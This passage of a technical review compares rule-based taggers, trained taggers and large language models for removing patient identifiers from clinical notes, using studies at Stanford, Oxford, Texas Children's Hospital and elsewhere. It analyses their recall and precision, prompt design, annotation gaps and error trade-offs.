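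Moore and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa failed because most names in the i2b2 corpus are at the top of the note, near the record number, while in nursing notes they can occur anywhere. But the Google tagger was trained on the same corpus and found 92.9% of the names in the nursing notes, and both teams used Google's annotations of those notes. RoBERTa was also weak on the i2b2 test notes, where it found only 72% of the names and the Google tagger found 98.8%. RoBERTa's 39% therefore probably exaggerates how much a good transformer would lose in moving from i2b2 to nursing notes.

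The two Ontario collections are stronger evidence because their identifiers are real. In the Toronto reports, no program found more than 57% of the name words. RoBERTa's F1 on all identifiers was 0.79 and pyDeid's was 0.70, although pyDeid found four times as many of the names. Dates made up two thirds of the identifying words, so RoBERTa scored higher overall despite its failure on names.

Deleting every word that either RoBERTa or pyDeid marked gave a recall of 88% to 99% on all identifiers, depending on the collection. In the nursing notes, this combination had a recall of 98% but an F1 of only 0.31, which implies that about 18% of the deleted words were identifiers.

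Other taggers have also done worse at a second institution. In *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes*, from 2019, a neural tagger's F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.86. That study and the 2016 contest on psychiatric notes give a better idea than the 39% figure of how much performance a competent tagger loses, though a ten-point drop is still large.

### SHIELD: a large model trains a small one

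If taggers work best on notes like those they learned from, each hospital needs its own notes with the identifiers marked, and marking is slow. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) had a large language model mark notes at Stanford, then trained a small tagger on them. They also built a new test set, the SHIELD corpus.

The test set has 1,381 notes and 10,229 identifiers in nine categories. The team chose the notes with an algorithm that repeatedly picks the one that adds most to the coverage of under-represented groups, defined by the patient's age, sex, race and ethnicity and by the note's type and length. A random sample would have consisted mostly of common kinds of note. The chosen set tests a tool on more kinds of text, but the tool's average score doesn't predict how many identifiers it would miss in the hospital's ordinary mix of notes.

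A language model first marked the identifiers in each note, and two of 12 trained reviewers then independently checked the note. The team accepted marks on which both agreed, and a senior annotator settled the rest. Reviewers who start from a model's marks may overlook identifiers the model missed. If so, the answer key lacks those identifiers, and every recall figure is somewhat too high, especially for models similar to the one that marked the notes.

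Before release, the team replaced the identifiers with surrogates, shifted each patient's dates by 3 to 90 days and changed ages above 89 to 89. The rest of the text is from real Stanford notes.

The training had three steps:

1. The team refined a prompt on a small part of the SHIELD notes until a large model extracted identifiers well.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, used the prompt to mark about 13,000 other Stanford notes.
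3. The team trained two small models on these marks. The better one, a version of DeBERTa v3, has 184 million parameters and runs on an ordinary workstation.

In this method, called distillation, the large model is the teacher and the small one is the student. The student's training data included no SHIELD notes. The table compares the two models on the SHIELD notes, counting an identifier as found if the model covered at least 80% of its characters.

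| Category | Identifiers | Teacher precision | Teacher recall | Student precision | Student recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' names | 1,031 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Doctors' names | 2,598 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Dates | 3,547 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Hospitals | 922 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Other places | 445 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| ID numbers | 728 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
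| Ages | 363 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Telephone numbers | 513 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Web and email addresses | 82 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Average of the nine categories | | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Across all 10,229 identifiers, the student had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.88. The teacher's recall was about 0.94 when its results are weighted by the number of identifiers in each category, so the student missed about twice as many. The student missed about 124 of the 1,031 patient names, and the teacher missed about 52.

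Some of these misses are less serious than they look, because the student often removed part of an address and left a fragment. It found 87% of the words in places but covered only 55% of places well enough to count. Its recall on patients' names was only slightly better when counted by word (0.90), so most of those misses were not partial removals.

The team also tested three other large models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as Flash. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that a hospital can run on its own computers, found 89% of the patients' names, almost the same as the student. Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, found 84% with a precision of only 0.50. None found more than 66% of the places, so a student trained on any of their marks would probably have had the same weakness.

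The student was trained and scored on Stanford notes. On the i2b2 2014 corpus, it found 79% of patients' names, 39% of hospitals and 26% of other places. Its recall on dates, ID numbers and telephone numbers was at least 0.94 on Stanford's own radiology reports, but on the i2b2 notes recall fell to 0.64 for ID numbers and 0.56 for telephone numbers. This drop conflicts with Posada and colleagues' conclusion that all three transfer reliably between institutions.

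Two older taggers trained only on Stanford radiology reports show the opposite pattern. The newer of the two found nearly all the doctors' names and ID numbers in those reports, but in the SHIELD notes it found only 42% of the doctors' names and no places or web addresses. The team suggests using specialised taggers for the types of note they specialise in and the broader model for the rest.

One reason for distillation is cost. The team estimates that running Gemini 2.5 Flash over Stanford's whole archive, about 158 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), would cost about $694,000, while the student costs almost nothing per note. But 97% of that estimate is for Gemini's output, which the team assumes would have 3.4 times as many tokens as the input. If identifiers are as dense as in SHIELD, that is more than 130 output tokens per identifier. A shorter output format would cost much less.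 Distillation also exposes less patient data, though a cloud model still has to read the 13,000 notes used for training.

### Speed, size and unfamiliar names

Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, compared models from BERT, with 110 million parameters, up to language models with about 70 billion. They trained the smaller ones on 1,000 MIMIC discharge summaries. They did not train the largest, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and instead used a prompt refined on five notes. Both models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of how current language models perform. The last column shows recall when the English notes contained names, addresses and telephone numbers generated for Bengali speakers.

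| Model | Precision | Recall | Words per second | Recall, Bengali identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2,048 | 0.75 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2,446 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1,271 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 423 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (prompt only) | 0.75 | 0.97 | 10 | 0.96 |
| pyDeid (rules) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 4,490 | 0.59 |

BERT processed 100 notes in 67 seconds on one graphics processor, while Llama 70B took more than three and a half hours on two. At those speeds, a million notes would take BERT about eight days and Llama 70B about four years. Part of the difference comes from the prompt, which required the large models to reproduce the whole text with the identifiers replaced. A model that only listed the identifiers would generate much less text.

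Training BERT required few marked notes. Its recall was 0.996 after training on 250 summaries, which contained roughly 17,500 identifying words, and 0.999 after training on 2,000 summaries. It also seemed to transfer well. After training on MIMIC notes, BERT had a recall of 0.98 on referral letters to rheumatologists in Alberta.

However, the identifiers in both collections came from the same program, Faker, which draws names and addresses from fixed lists. The Alberta test therefore changed the style of the notes but kept the same kind of identifiers. When the team switched Faker from American identifiers to those of other languages, BERT's recall fell to between 0.75 and 0.83. The drop was largest for names, with BERT finding only about 53% of Bengali names and 59% of Hindi ones, compared with all of the British ones. Llama 70B found 99% of the names in every group but deleted far more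 harmless text. Most models found masculine and feminine names about equally often, but pyDeid found 80% of feminine Mandarin names and only 69% of masculine ones.

More varied training data closed most of this gap. Zambare and colleagues trained BERT on identifiers from several languages and regions, leaving out the group they tested it on. Its recall on the Bengali identifiers rose from 0.75 to 0.995, and its recall on every other group was at least 0.975. These test identifiers also came from Faker, whose lists are short for some languages, so recall on real patients' names may be lower.

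## The Oxford comparison of language models and dedicated tools

The taggers in the previous section all learned from marked notes. A general language model needs only written instructions, so a hospital with no marked notes can try one straight away. Researchers began trying this in 2023 with OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced those, so the scores from these early studies are now mainly of historical interest.

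### The first studies

In *DeID-GPT*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) put HIPAA's list of identifiers into a prompt and sent it to a language model with each medical report, and the model returned the report with the identifiers deleted. They described this as the first attempt of its kind on medical reports. Part of the appeal was cost, since they estimated that cleaning 100 million words by hand would cost $250,000. GPT-4 had an accuracy of 99% on the i2b2 2014 corpus, compared with 97% for a ClinicalBERT tagger trained on marked notes. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the scores from eight studies of language models but lists no precision or recall for either model.

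Altalla' and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on 100 discharge summaries from a single centre in Jordan. It had a precision of 99% and a recall of 83%, so it deleted almost nothing by mistake but left about one identifier in six in the text.

Using GPT-4 usually means sending patients' notes outside the hospital. Wiest, Leßmann and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Anonymizing medical documents with local, privacy preserving large language models* by running open models on local hardware. Their program, LLM-Anonymizer, splits a letter into pieces of 4,000 characters and has the model fill in a form with the patient's name, date of birth, address and ID number. A separate step then searches the letter for those strings and deletes them. The model never rewrites the letter, so it cannot add anything to it. Short strings are a likely weakness, because if the model extracts a house number of 12,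 the search could also delete a laboratory value of 12.

On 100 letters from a hospital in Dresden, the program found 97.9% of the identifying text, with a precision of 74.3%, when it used Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. It still missed something in 19 letters, although the list of identifiers was much shorter than HIPAA's and left out clinicians' names and dates of treatment. A later version of the study covered 250 letters. Aghakasiri and colleagues give its recall as 99% and its precision as about 80%, which they read off a graph.

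### What 99% accuracy means

Accuracy is the share of all words that a tool treats correctly, including the non-identifying words it leaves alone. Most words in a clinical note are non-identifying, so a tool can have high accuracy even if it removes very little. In the Oxford records described below, 17,496 of 479,760 words (3.65%) were identifying, so a tool that removed nothing would have an accuracy of 96.35%.

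If π is the share of words that are identifying, R the recall and P the precision, then

accuracy = 1 − π(1 − R) − πR(1 − P)/P.

The first subtraction is for missed identifiers and the second for needless deletions. With π at 3.65%, a tool that deleted nothing by mistake could miss 27% of the identifying words and still be 99% accurate.

On the Dresden letters, Llama 3 70B and a small version of Llama 2 adapted to German had nearly the same accuracy, 99.2% and 99.1%. But the small model's recall was only 76.6%, so it missed more than ten times as much identifying text as Llama 3 70B.

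Studies also define accuracy differently. Sousa and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on the i2b2 notes with no examples in the prompt. Aghakasiri and colleagues list its accuracy in that test as 0.41, its precision as 0.48 and its recall as 0.75. Liu and colleagues had reported an accuracy of 0.99 for GPT-4 on notes from the same collection. The 0.41 figure fits the formula TP/(TP + FP + FN), which leaves out the harmless words that the model correctly kept. On notes with Oxford's density of identifiers, the same precision and recall would give an ordinary accuracy of about 96%, slightly lower than the accuracy of removing nothing.

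### The Oxford records

*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine systems on the same 3,650 records and reported precision and recall for most of the systems. The records dated from 2020 to 2022 and came from Oxford University Hospitals, a National Health Service (NHS) group of four hospitals. They consisted of 1,000 general radiology reports, 1,000 histopathology reports (descriptions of tissue samples) and 1,650 X-ray, CT and MR records of the shoulder, arm and hand.

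Two clinicians marked every record and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their list of identifiers followed the HIPAA categories and added professional details, such as titles, and the names of hospitals and other healthcare organisations. The team counted a word as found if a tool removed it under any label.

The four dedicated tools were the Azure de-identification service, which Microsoft sells as a cloud service; AnonCAT, from a group at King's College London; and BERT and RoBERTa taggers trained on i2b2 notes. The five language models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Llama 3 8B from Meta, Phi-3 mini from Microsoft and Gemma 7B from Google. The team ran all the tests between April and June 2024, so the study includes no newer language models.

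In each prompt, the team told the model to replace identifiers with their category, listed the categories and forbade any additional text. They ran each model with zero, one, five and ten worked examples taken from outside the test records.

### Recall and precision

The table gives each system's overall scores. The last two columns convert them into errors for every 1,000 identifying words in the records.

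| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Missed | Needlessly deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure service | 95.0% | 92.8% | 0.939 | 50 | 74 |
| AnonCAT, after tuning | 85.0% | 97.8% | 0.910 | 150 | 19 |
| GPT-4, ten examples | 92.4% | 87.4% | 0.898 | 76 | 133 |
| GPT-3.5, ten examples | 80.7% | 85.6% | 0.831 | 193 | 136 |
| Phi-3 mini, ten examples | 90.4% | 29.7% | 0.448 | 96 | 2,140 |
| Llama 3 8B, five examples | 99.0% | 7.7% | 0.198 | 10 | 11,870 |

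The Azure service did better than GPT-4 on both measures. Microsoft supplied the service for free and paid about $1,000 for the study's computing, but Kuo and colleagues state that the company had no input into the design or analysis.

The tuned AnonCAT ranks second by F1 and GPT-4 third. But per 1,000 identifying words, GPT-4 missed 74 fewer than AnonCAT and deleted 114 more harmless words, or about 1.5 extra deletions for each additional identifying word it caught. A hospital that considers a miss at least twice as bad as a needless deletion should therefore prefer GPT-4 to AnonCAT.

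Llama 3 8B had the highest recall of any system. Compared with the Azure service, it made nearly 300 more needless deletions for each additional identifier it caught. At a precision of 7.7%, it would have deleted about 45% of all harmless words.

Other figures in the paper suggest that the loss was smaller. An F1 of 0.198 with that recall corresponds to a precision of 11%. Llama's outputs also differed from the original records by an average of 71 single-character changes, about the same as the clinicians' redactions, whereas deleting nearly half the words would require several hundred. In the samples it read, the team found that the small models had deleted diagnoses and symptoms, but how much text Llama removed is uncertain.

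Worked examples mostly helped the models avoid deleting text they should have kept. GPT-3.5's F1 rose from 0.530 with no examples to 0.831 with ten, almost entirely because its precision improved, and its recall hardly changed. With few examples, it had deleted diagnoses and pathology details. Phi-3 mini's F1 rose from 0.146 to 0.448. An operator who wants to miss fewer identifiers would therefore have to change something else in the prompt.

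The RoBERTa tagger found 97.9% of the name words without being adapted to Oxford's records. This is further reason to think that the 39% Moore and colleagues measured for a similar model was unusually low.

### What tuning did to AnonCAT

AnonCAT was the only system the team retrained. They added categories it lacked, such as hospital names and professional titles, trained it further on 365 of the marked records and tested it on the other 3,285. According to the preprint of the study, *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record deidentification*, F1 rose from 0.851 to 0.910. The published paper gives the untuned model's recall only by category.

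| Category | Words in all records | Recall before tuning | Recall after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 6,901 | 98.1% | 78.5% |
| Dates | 3,641 | 82.4% | 95.4% |
| Medical record numbers | 1,408 | 52.8% | 91.1% |
| Telephone numbers | 334 | 23.6% | 98.7% |

The gain on telephone numbers came from learning the format of the hospital's internal extensions and pager numbers. The loss on names surprised the team, who suggest it was due to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier abilities while it learns new ones.

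Across all 3,650 records, these percentages mean that the tuned model would find about 1,260 more dates, record numbers and telephone numbers than before, but about 1,350 fewer name words, so its total recall on the four categories fell slightly. The better F1 must have come from higher precision or from the remaining categories, which were mostly the hospital names and titles the team had just added. A hospital that looked only at F1 would have replaced a model that missed 2% of name words with one that missed 21%. Running both versions and deleting whatever either one marks would probably keep most of the gains without the drop in name recall, though with somewhat lower precision.

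### Text that was not in the record

Gemma 7B added text to every output the team read. The additions included a made-up injury from a month earlier, treatment recommendations and a doctor's appointment for the next day. The model also translated some of the text into other languages. Its precision was 2.1%, whereas deleting every word would give 3.65%, which suggests that the scoring counted some of the added words as deletions.

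Phi-3 mini and Llama 3 8B also added material when the prompt contained five examples or fewer, either statements that a text contained no identifiers or long strings of punctuation. The team saw no such additions with ten examples, or in any output from the two GPT models or the dedicated tools. They read 50 outputs for each model at each setting. Finding no added material in 50 outputs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, or roughly 200 of the 3,650 records.

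This error comes from the way the team used the models. A tagger labels the words that are already there, and LLM-Anonymizer deletes strings from the original letter, so neither can insert a sentence. A model that returns the whole note generates every word again and can change any of them. A missing diagnosis leaves a visible gap, but a researcher who reads about an injury that never happened has no reason to doubt it. (The Alberta researchers whose survey appears above also measured how often de-identification changes clinical facts, which a later section covers.)

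A hospital can catch most invented text automatically, because a correctly redacted note contains, apart from the placeholders, only words from the original in their original order. A short program can check this and reject any note that fails. Andrew Soltan, one of the study's two lead researchers, called careful validation "critical before deployment" in the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Can AI models rival humans in anonymising patient data?* (2025).

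### From pathology reports to X-rays

GPT-4's F1 was 0.949 on general histopathology reports and 0.672 on X-ray records of the arm and shoulder. Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to how the reports are written. Oxford's histopathology reports follow a template, with specimen numbers in a consistent format. The X-ray reports are free text and mention many fractures named after people. A model can mistake "Colles", a common fracture of the wrist, for the name of a patient or doctor, as earlier tools did with "Huntington" and "Foley".

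Some of the fall may simply reflect differences in the density of identifiers between Oxford's report types, since a lower density reduces precision, as in the PhysioNet nursing notes. If GPT-4 made errors at its overall rates in reports where only 1% of the words were identifying, its precision would fall from 87% to 65% and its F1 from 0.90 to 0.76. A hospital would also want to know whether recall or precision fell.

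Performance varied least between report types for the tuned AnonCAT, followed by the Azure service. The older GPT-3.5 and the other language models from Meta and Microsoft varied more than these two tools. If a hospital has many kinds of document, testing a language model on one kind is therefore a poor guide to its performance on the rest.

### The clinicians' own misses

The Oxford researchers also measured how well people do the same job. They took the most senior clinician's marks as correct and scored the second clinician against them, which gave a recall of 98.6% and a precision of 96.7%.

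Every disagreement arose because one clinician had overlooked a word that both agreed was an identifier once someone pointed it out. The 3.3% of marks that counted against the second clinician's precision were therefore identifiers that the senior one had missed, not needless deletions. The second clinician missed about 1.4% of what the senior one found. If their oversights were unrelated, both would have overlooked the same word about 0.05% of the time, which amounts to eight words in the whole collection. The true number is probably higher, because a word that is easy for one reader to overlook is usually easy for the other to overlook too.

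The Azure service missed 5.0% of the identifying words, about one and a half times as many as one clinician and three and a half times as many as the other. It also deleted harmless words, which the clinicians almost never did. The NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's announcement nevertheless describes the service as closely matching human reviewers. The two clinicians were much more thorough, though, than the three who marked deid's nursing notes in 2008, who found 81% of the identifiers on average.

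Kuo and colleagues propose judging tools by precedent, noting that researchers already use the MIMIC notes and that the method behind those notes had a recall of 0.943 in testing. They conclude that the Azure service, the tuned AnonCAT and GPT-4 performed similarly. But AnonCAT's recall of 0.850 means it missed identifiers at almost three times the rate of the precedent, so it does not belong in that group. The precedent is also weak, because 0.943 is deid's estimated recall, which deid's own developers thought was probably too low for public release of the notes.

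### Thirty-one patients' names

Of the 6,901 name words in the Oxford records, 6,870 belonged to healthcare workers and only 31 to patients. Missing all 31 would have lowered a tool's recall on names by less than half a percentage point. GPT-4 missed about 83 name words, and the published scores do not show whether any belonged to a patient.

Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure recall on patients' names. With only 31 such names, even a tool that found them all could, with 95% confidence, have a true miss rate as high as 9%. The Oxford study is good evidence on how well these tools remove doctors' names, dates and hospital numbers from radiology and pathology reports, but it provides almost no evidence on how often they fail to remove a patient's name.

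Later tests, such as Stanford's, contain more names. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 95% of the patients' names in the Stanford test. The next section gives scores from Texas Children's Hospital for models from 2026.

Some recent studies still use models from 2024. *Anonymization of Portuguese Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, published in 2026, compared two sizes of Llama on 500 outpatient notes from a Brazilian hospital. Of 346 names, Llama 3.1 8B missed 78 and Llama 3.3 70B missed 11. Each also deleted more than 200 items that were not names, so the larger model was better at finding names but little better at leaving other text alone. A hybrid system that added another component to the larger model missed 17 names and made only ten needless deletions. Compared with the larger model alone, it missed six more names but avoided 192 needless deletions, or 32 for each extra missed name.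 The hybrid is therefore the better choice unless a missed name is more than 32 times as bad as a needless deletion.

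## Texas Children's Hospital: adjusting recall through the prompt

In the Oxford tests, worked examples mainly kept the language models from deleting harmless text and did little to raise recall. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (August 2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, tried to raise recall by changing the instructions. They noticed that models working from HIPAA's list of identifiers left in abbreviations, building names and codes that only the hospital's staff would understand, so they described these in the prompt. The models they tested are about two years newer than Oxford's.

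### The notes and the scoring

The team drew 100 notes at random from the pediatric oncology service at Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. A pediatric oncologist trained three annotators to look for local identifiers as well as the HIPAA categories. They marked 5,322 identifiers, or 53 per note, about seven times as many per note as in Stanford's SHIELD notes. Dates made up 72% and names 22%. The annotators settled doubtful cases by consensus instead of marking every note separately and comparing the results, so the study has no measure of how often an annotator missed an identifier.

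The eight language models were Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, two open GPT-oss models from OpenAI, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 from Chinese companies. The team compared them with four other systems. TiDE, an older Stanford system, combines a tagger, patterns and a list of each patient's known details, but it ran without those lists because the other systems had none. The other three were OpenMed PII, a trained tagger; a set of patterns; and the same patterns combined with spaCy, a general-purpose language toolkit.

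Each language model returned the whole note with a label such as NAME or DATE in place of each identifier. The team searched the output for the text of every marked identifier and counted each one that remained as a miss. A date removed under the wrong label still counted as found. A label that matched no marked identifier counted as a needless deletion.

Under this rule, a model that skipped a paragraph would get credit for removing every identifier in it, although the team treated any output shorter than half the note as a complete failure. The name of a patient called May could be counted as leaked because the month was still in the text. Partial masking was supposed to count as a miss, but Palacios and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have credited some partial removals, such as deleting "Children's Hospital" and leaving "Texas".

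The table gives scores for the four best language models and the four other systems, with only the HIPAA categories in the prompt. The last two columns are counts against the 5,322 marked identifiers, and some of these counts were calculated from the percentages.

| System | Recall | Precision | Missed | Needlessly deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% | 211 | 679 |
| Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | 88% | 367 | 670 |
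| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 69.8% | 90 | 2,264 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.9% | 61.3% | 165 | 3,251 |
| OpenMed PII | 80.1% | 69.4% | 1,060 | 1,880 |
| Patterns and spaCy | 77.3% | 34.4% | 1,210 | 7,832 |
| TiDE | 75.9% | 80% | 1,280 | 1,010 |
| Patterns only | 57.4% | 96.4% | 2,270 | 110 |

(GLM-5 was also among the four best by F1, but the published text gives few separate figures for it, so Kimi takes its place.)

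Patterns alone did as well as they did because most of the identifiers were dates. TiDE found every medical record number but only 48% of telephone numbers and 16% of the identifiers in the catch-all category, many of which were pager codes and internal extensions in unusual formats.

Palacios and colleagues call recall the primary measure but choose between systems by F1, on which Sonnet scores highest. DeepSeek missed 121 fewer identifiers than Sonnet but made 1,585 more needless deletions, or about 13 for each additional identifier it caught. A hospital that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a needless deletion would do better with DeepSeek. But only about 60% of DeepSeek's notes were free of leaks, and no model exceeded 65%. With 53 identifiers in the average note, a recall of 98.3% still leaves nearly one miss per note.

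### Three prompts

The team wrote three versions of the prompt, each adding to the one before:

1. The HIPAA prompt (which the study calls Baseline) lists the 18 Safe Harbor categories with examples and tells the model to change nothing else.
2. The local prompt (Targeted) adds four kinds of identifier: staff names next to credentials, pager and internal phone numbers, names and abbreviations of institutions, and names of buildings. Each comes with pairs of wrong and right redactions.
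3. The balanced prompt (Precision) adds a warning against over-redaction, with similar pairs for clock times, laboratory and vital-sign values, drug doses, ages under 90, words for relatives, and clinical abbreviations. It ends by telling the model to redact if it is truly unsure.

The table follows Sonnet 4.6 through the three, averaged over five runs.

| Prompt | Recall | Precision | F1 | Missed | Needlessly deleted |
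|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | 0.958 | 0.881 | 0.918 | 224 | 690 |
| Local | 0.975 | 0.807 | 0.883 | 133 | 1,240 |
| Balanced | 0.969 | 0.829 | 0.893 | 165 | 1,060 |

The local prompt caught about 90 more identifiers than the HIPAA prompt but made about 550 more needless deletions, or about six for each additional identifier. The balanced prompt made about 180 fewer needless deletions than the local prompt but missed 32 more identifiers. By these counts, a hospital that considers a miss four times as bad as a needless deletion would do best with the HIPAA prompt, and one that considers it ten times as bad would do best with the local prompt. The balanced prompt is not the best choice at any weighting, although the margins are small. Accounting for gaps in the human marking changes this ranking.

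### Identifiers that only the hospital recognises

In one representative run with the HIPAA prompt, 61 of Sonnet's 211 misses were local identifiers. Thirty-eight were abbreviations of institutions, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, which the models tended to treat as a clinical abbreviation. Fifteen were names of buildings or facilities, such as Mark Wallace Tower, and eight were codes for departments and clinics. The team separately counted four missed pager and extension numbers as borderline cases.

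The local prompt reduced the 61 misses to 13, most of them inside longer clinical phrases. Recall in the catch-all category rose from 0.548 to 0.791, but names contributed more to the overall gain because they are far more common. Recall on names rose from 0.928 to 0.971, which is about 50 more names found and more than half of the total improvement. Most of these names probably belonged to clinicians, since the addition to the prompt concerned staff names. The study gives a single recall for all names, so it does not show how many patients' names any model missed.

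Other systems also miss the names of clinics and hospitals. In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on emergency notes from Bordeaux. The model failed to fully clean 63 test notes, and 31 of those still named a health or social-care facility. In *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes*, reviewers found ten identifiers left in 480 eye-clinic notes that Philter had cleaned, and seven of the ten were names of private clinics.

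It is less clear whether US law requires a hospital to remove "TCH". Palacios and colleagues say that it does, citing the catch-all category of Safe Harbor and the Expert Determination standard. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* gives little support to the Safe Harbor argument. Its examples for the catch-all category are details that identify one person, such as a clinical trial record number or an occupation recorded as president of the state university, whereas "TCH" applies to every patient of a large hospital. HHS even lets hospitals keep a stand-alone "Newark, NJ" if its connection to the patient is unclear.

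The argument from Expert Determination is stronger, because an expert has to consider details in combination. Palacios and colleagues cite research on hospital discharge data from Washington State, which included the hospital and the diagnosis but no names. Using news reports, the researchers matched 35 of 81 named patients to their records. A specialist cancer hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment could identify a child in the same way. How much a deletion protects the patient also depends on what the recipient already knows. A researcher who receives notes from Texas Children's Hospital knows what "TCH" means, but would learn something new from the name of another clinic the child attended.

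### The same prompts on other models

In a single-run test, the local prompt raised recall by 2.3 points for Opus, 1.8 for Kimi and 1.4 for Sonnet, but lowered it by 14.1 points for MiniMax. A hospital that used the prompt with MiniMax would have missed many more patient identifiers.

The balanced prompt had the most effect on models that deleted too much. DeepSeek's precision rose from 0.698 with the HIPAA prompt to 0.806 with the balanced one, Kimi's from 0.613 to 0.816, and the larger GPT-oss model's from 0.198 to 0.924. With the HIPAA prompt, the larger GPT-oss model had made about four needless deletions for every correct one, and the team considers its behaviour unstable. Sonnet already made few needless deletions with the HIPAA prompt, and its precision fell with the balanced one. The smaller GPT-oss model used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned incomplete notes.

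These comparisons favour Sonnet, because the team developed the additions by studying Sonnet's mistakes. In *TIDE 2.0*, Stanford engineers had tuned a prompt for only one language model, so they declined to publish a comparison with others. They argued that it would measure the effort spent on each prompt rather than the models' ability.

### Identifiers that the annotators missed

When the Houston team reviewed the apparent errors, they found that some deletions counted as needless were real identifiers that the annotators had not marked. These included operating room codes, building names, and abbreviations such as "TCH" and "BCM" (Baylor College of Medicine). The models had flagged 414 such items across the 100 notes.

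The team chose the ten notes in which the models and the annotators disagreed most, and asked an expert to judge 49 of the flagged items in context. The expert confirmed all 49, but these items covered only 22 different terms, so the result is closer to 22 separate judgements than 49. Nobody formally reviewed the other 365 items. The team then marked the 22 terms wherever they appeared in the ten notes, which raised the number of identifiers there from 1,531 to 1,758.

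Against the original marks on these ten notes, Sonnet with the HIPAA prompt had a recall of 0.972. Against the new marks its recall was 0.847, although the outputs were of the same kind and only the answer key had changed. The size of the drop follows from a short formula. Suppose that annotators marked M identifiers and overlooked U, and that a tool found a share R of the marked ones and a share r of the overlooked ones. Then

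true recall = (R × M + r × U) / (M + U).

With M = 1,531, U = 227 and R = 0.972, true recall is 0.847 if r is zero. Sonnet therefore left in almost all of the 227 identifiers that the annotators had overlooked when it was given the HIPAA prompt, but removed 222 of them with the balanced prompt.

The new marks also made the balanced prompt look best. On the ten notes, it had a recall of 0.981 and a precision of 0.844, compared with 0.980 and 0.810 for the local prompt. The HIPAA prompt missed about eight times as many identifiers as either.

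Only a rough calculation is possible for all 100 notes. If all 414 flagged items were identifiers and the HIPAA prompt left every one in the text, its true recall would be about 0.89, not 0.958. If the balanced prompt removed all of them, its recall would hardly change and its precision would rise from 0.83 to about 0.90.

The same formula applies to any published recall, since each is measured only against the identifiers the annotators noticed. If an answer key lacks 1% of the identifiers and a tool misses those too, a measured recall of 0.99 means a true recall of about 0.98, or twice as many misses. Small differences between good tools may therefore reflect the answer key more than the tools. True recall can also be higher than measured recall, if a tool finds the overlooked identifiers more reliably than the marked ones.

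Comparing a model with people cannot show which identifiers both missed. If the model with the balanced prompt and the annotators had made their mistakes independently, they would have missed about 13 of the same identifiers (165 × 414 / 5,157). As with the two Oxford clinicians, the real number is probably higher.

Even before 2008, the clinicians who marked deid's nursing notes used a prototype program to search for anything they had missed, according to *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*. Human markers missed far less in Bordeaux than in Houston. Two experts in Bordeaux marked each note independently, and a third settled their differences. Dorémus and colleagues checked notes marked as free of identifiers and found nine identifiers that the experts had missed, which raised the total from 1,919 to 1,928 and barely changed the scores.

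The Bordeaux models had flagged 65 such notes, so most of those flags were wrong, whereas the Houston expert agreed with every item reviewed. A hospital should therefore have someone check what a model flags before adding it to the answer key. The smaller gap in Bordeaux also suggests that independent double marking is worth the extra work, because a second reader can catch what the first misses.

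### Second passes and votes

Palacios and colleagues tested 14 designs that made more than one model call per note, which could catch identifiers missed on the first pass. On the ten re-marked notes, none had a better F1 than a single pass with the balanced prompt.

In the simplest design, Sonnet reread its own cleaned text and searched for remaining identifiers. When it could rewrite the text freely, it sometimes reformatted the note or added commentary, and F1 fell to 0.782. Requiring a structured list of changes fixed this, but Sonnet then made only 20 further replacements.

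In another design, Sonnet deleted aggressively and Opus then restored anything that was clearly clinical. Its average F1 was 0.906, compared with 0.907 for the single pass, but it varied much more from run to run. Its best run reached 0.942 and made 116 needless deletions, compared with about 320 for the single pass, but it missed 89 identifiers, compared with about 33. It avoided fewer than four needless deletions for each additional identifier it missed. Most hospitals would prefer the single pass to that run, despite its lower F1.

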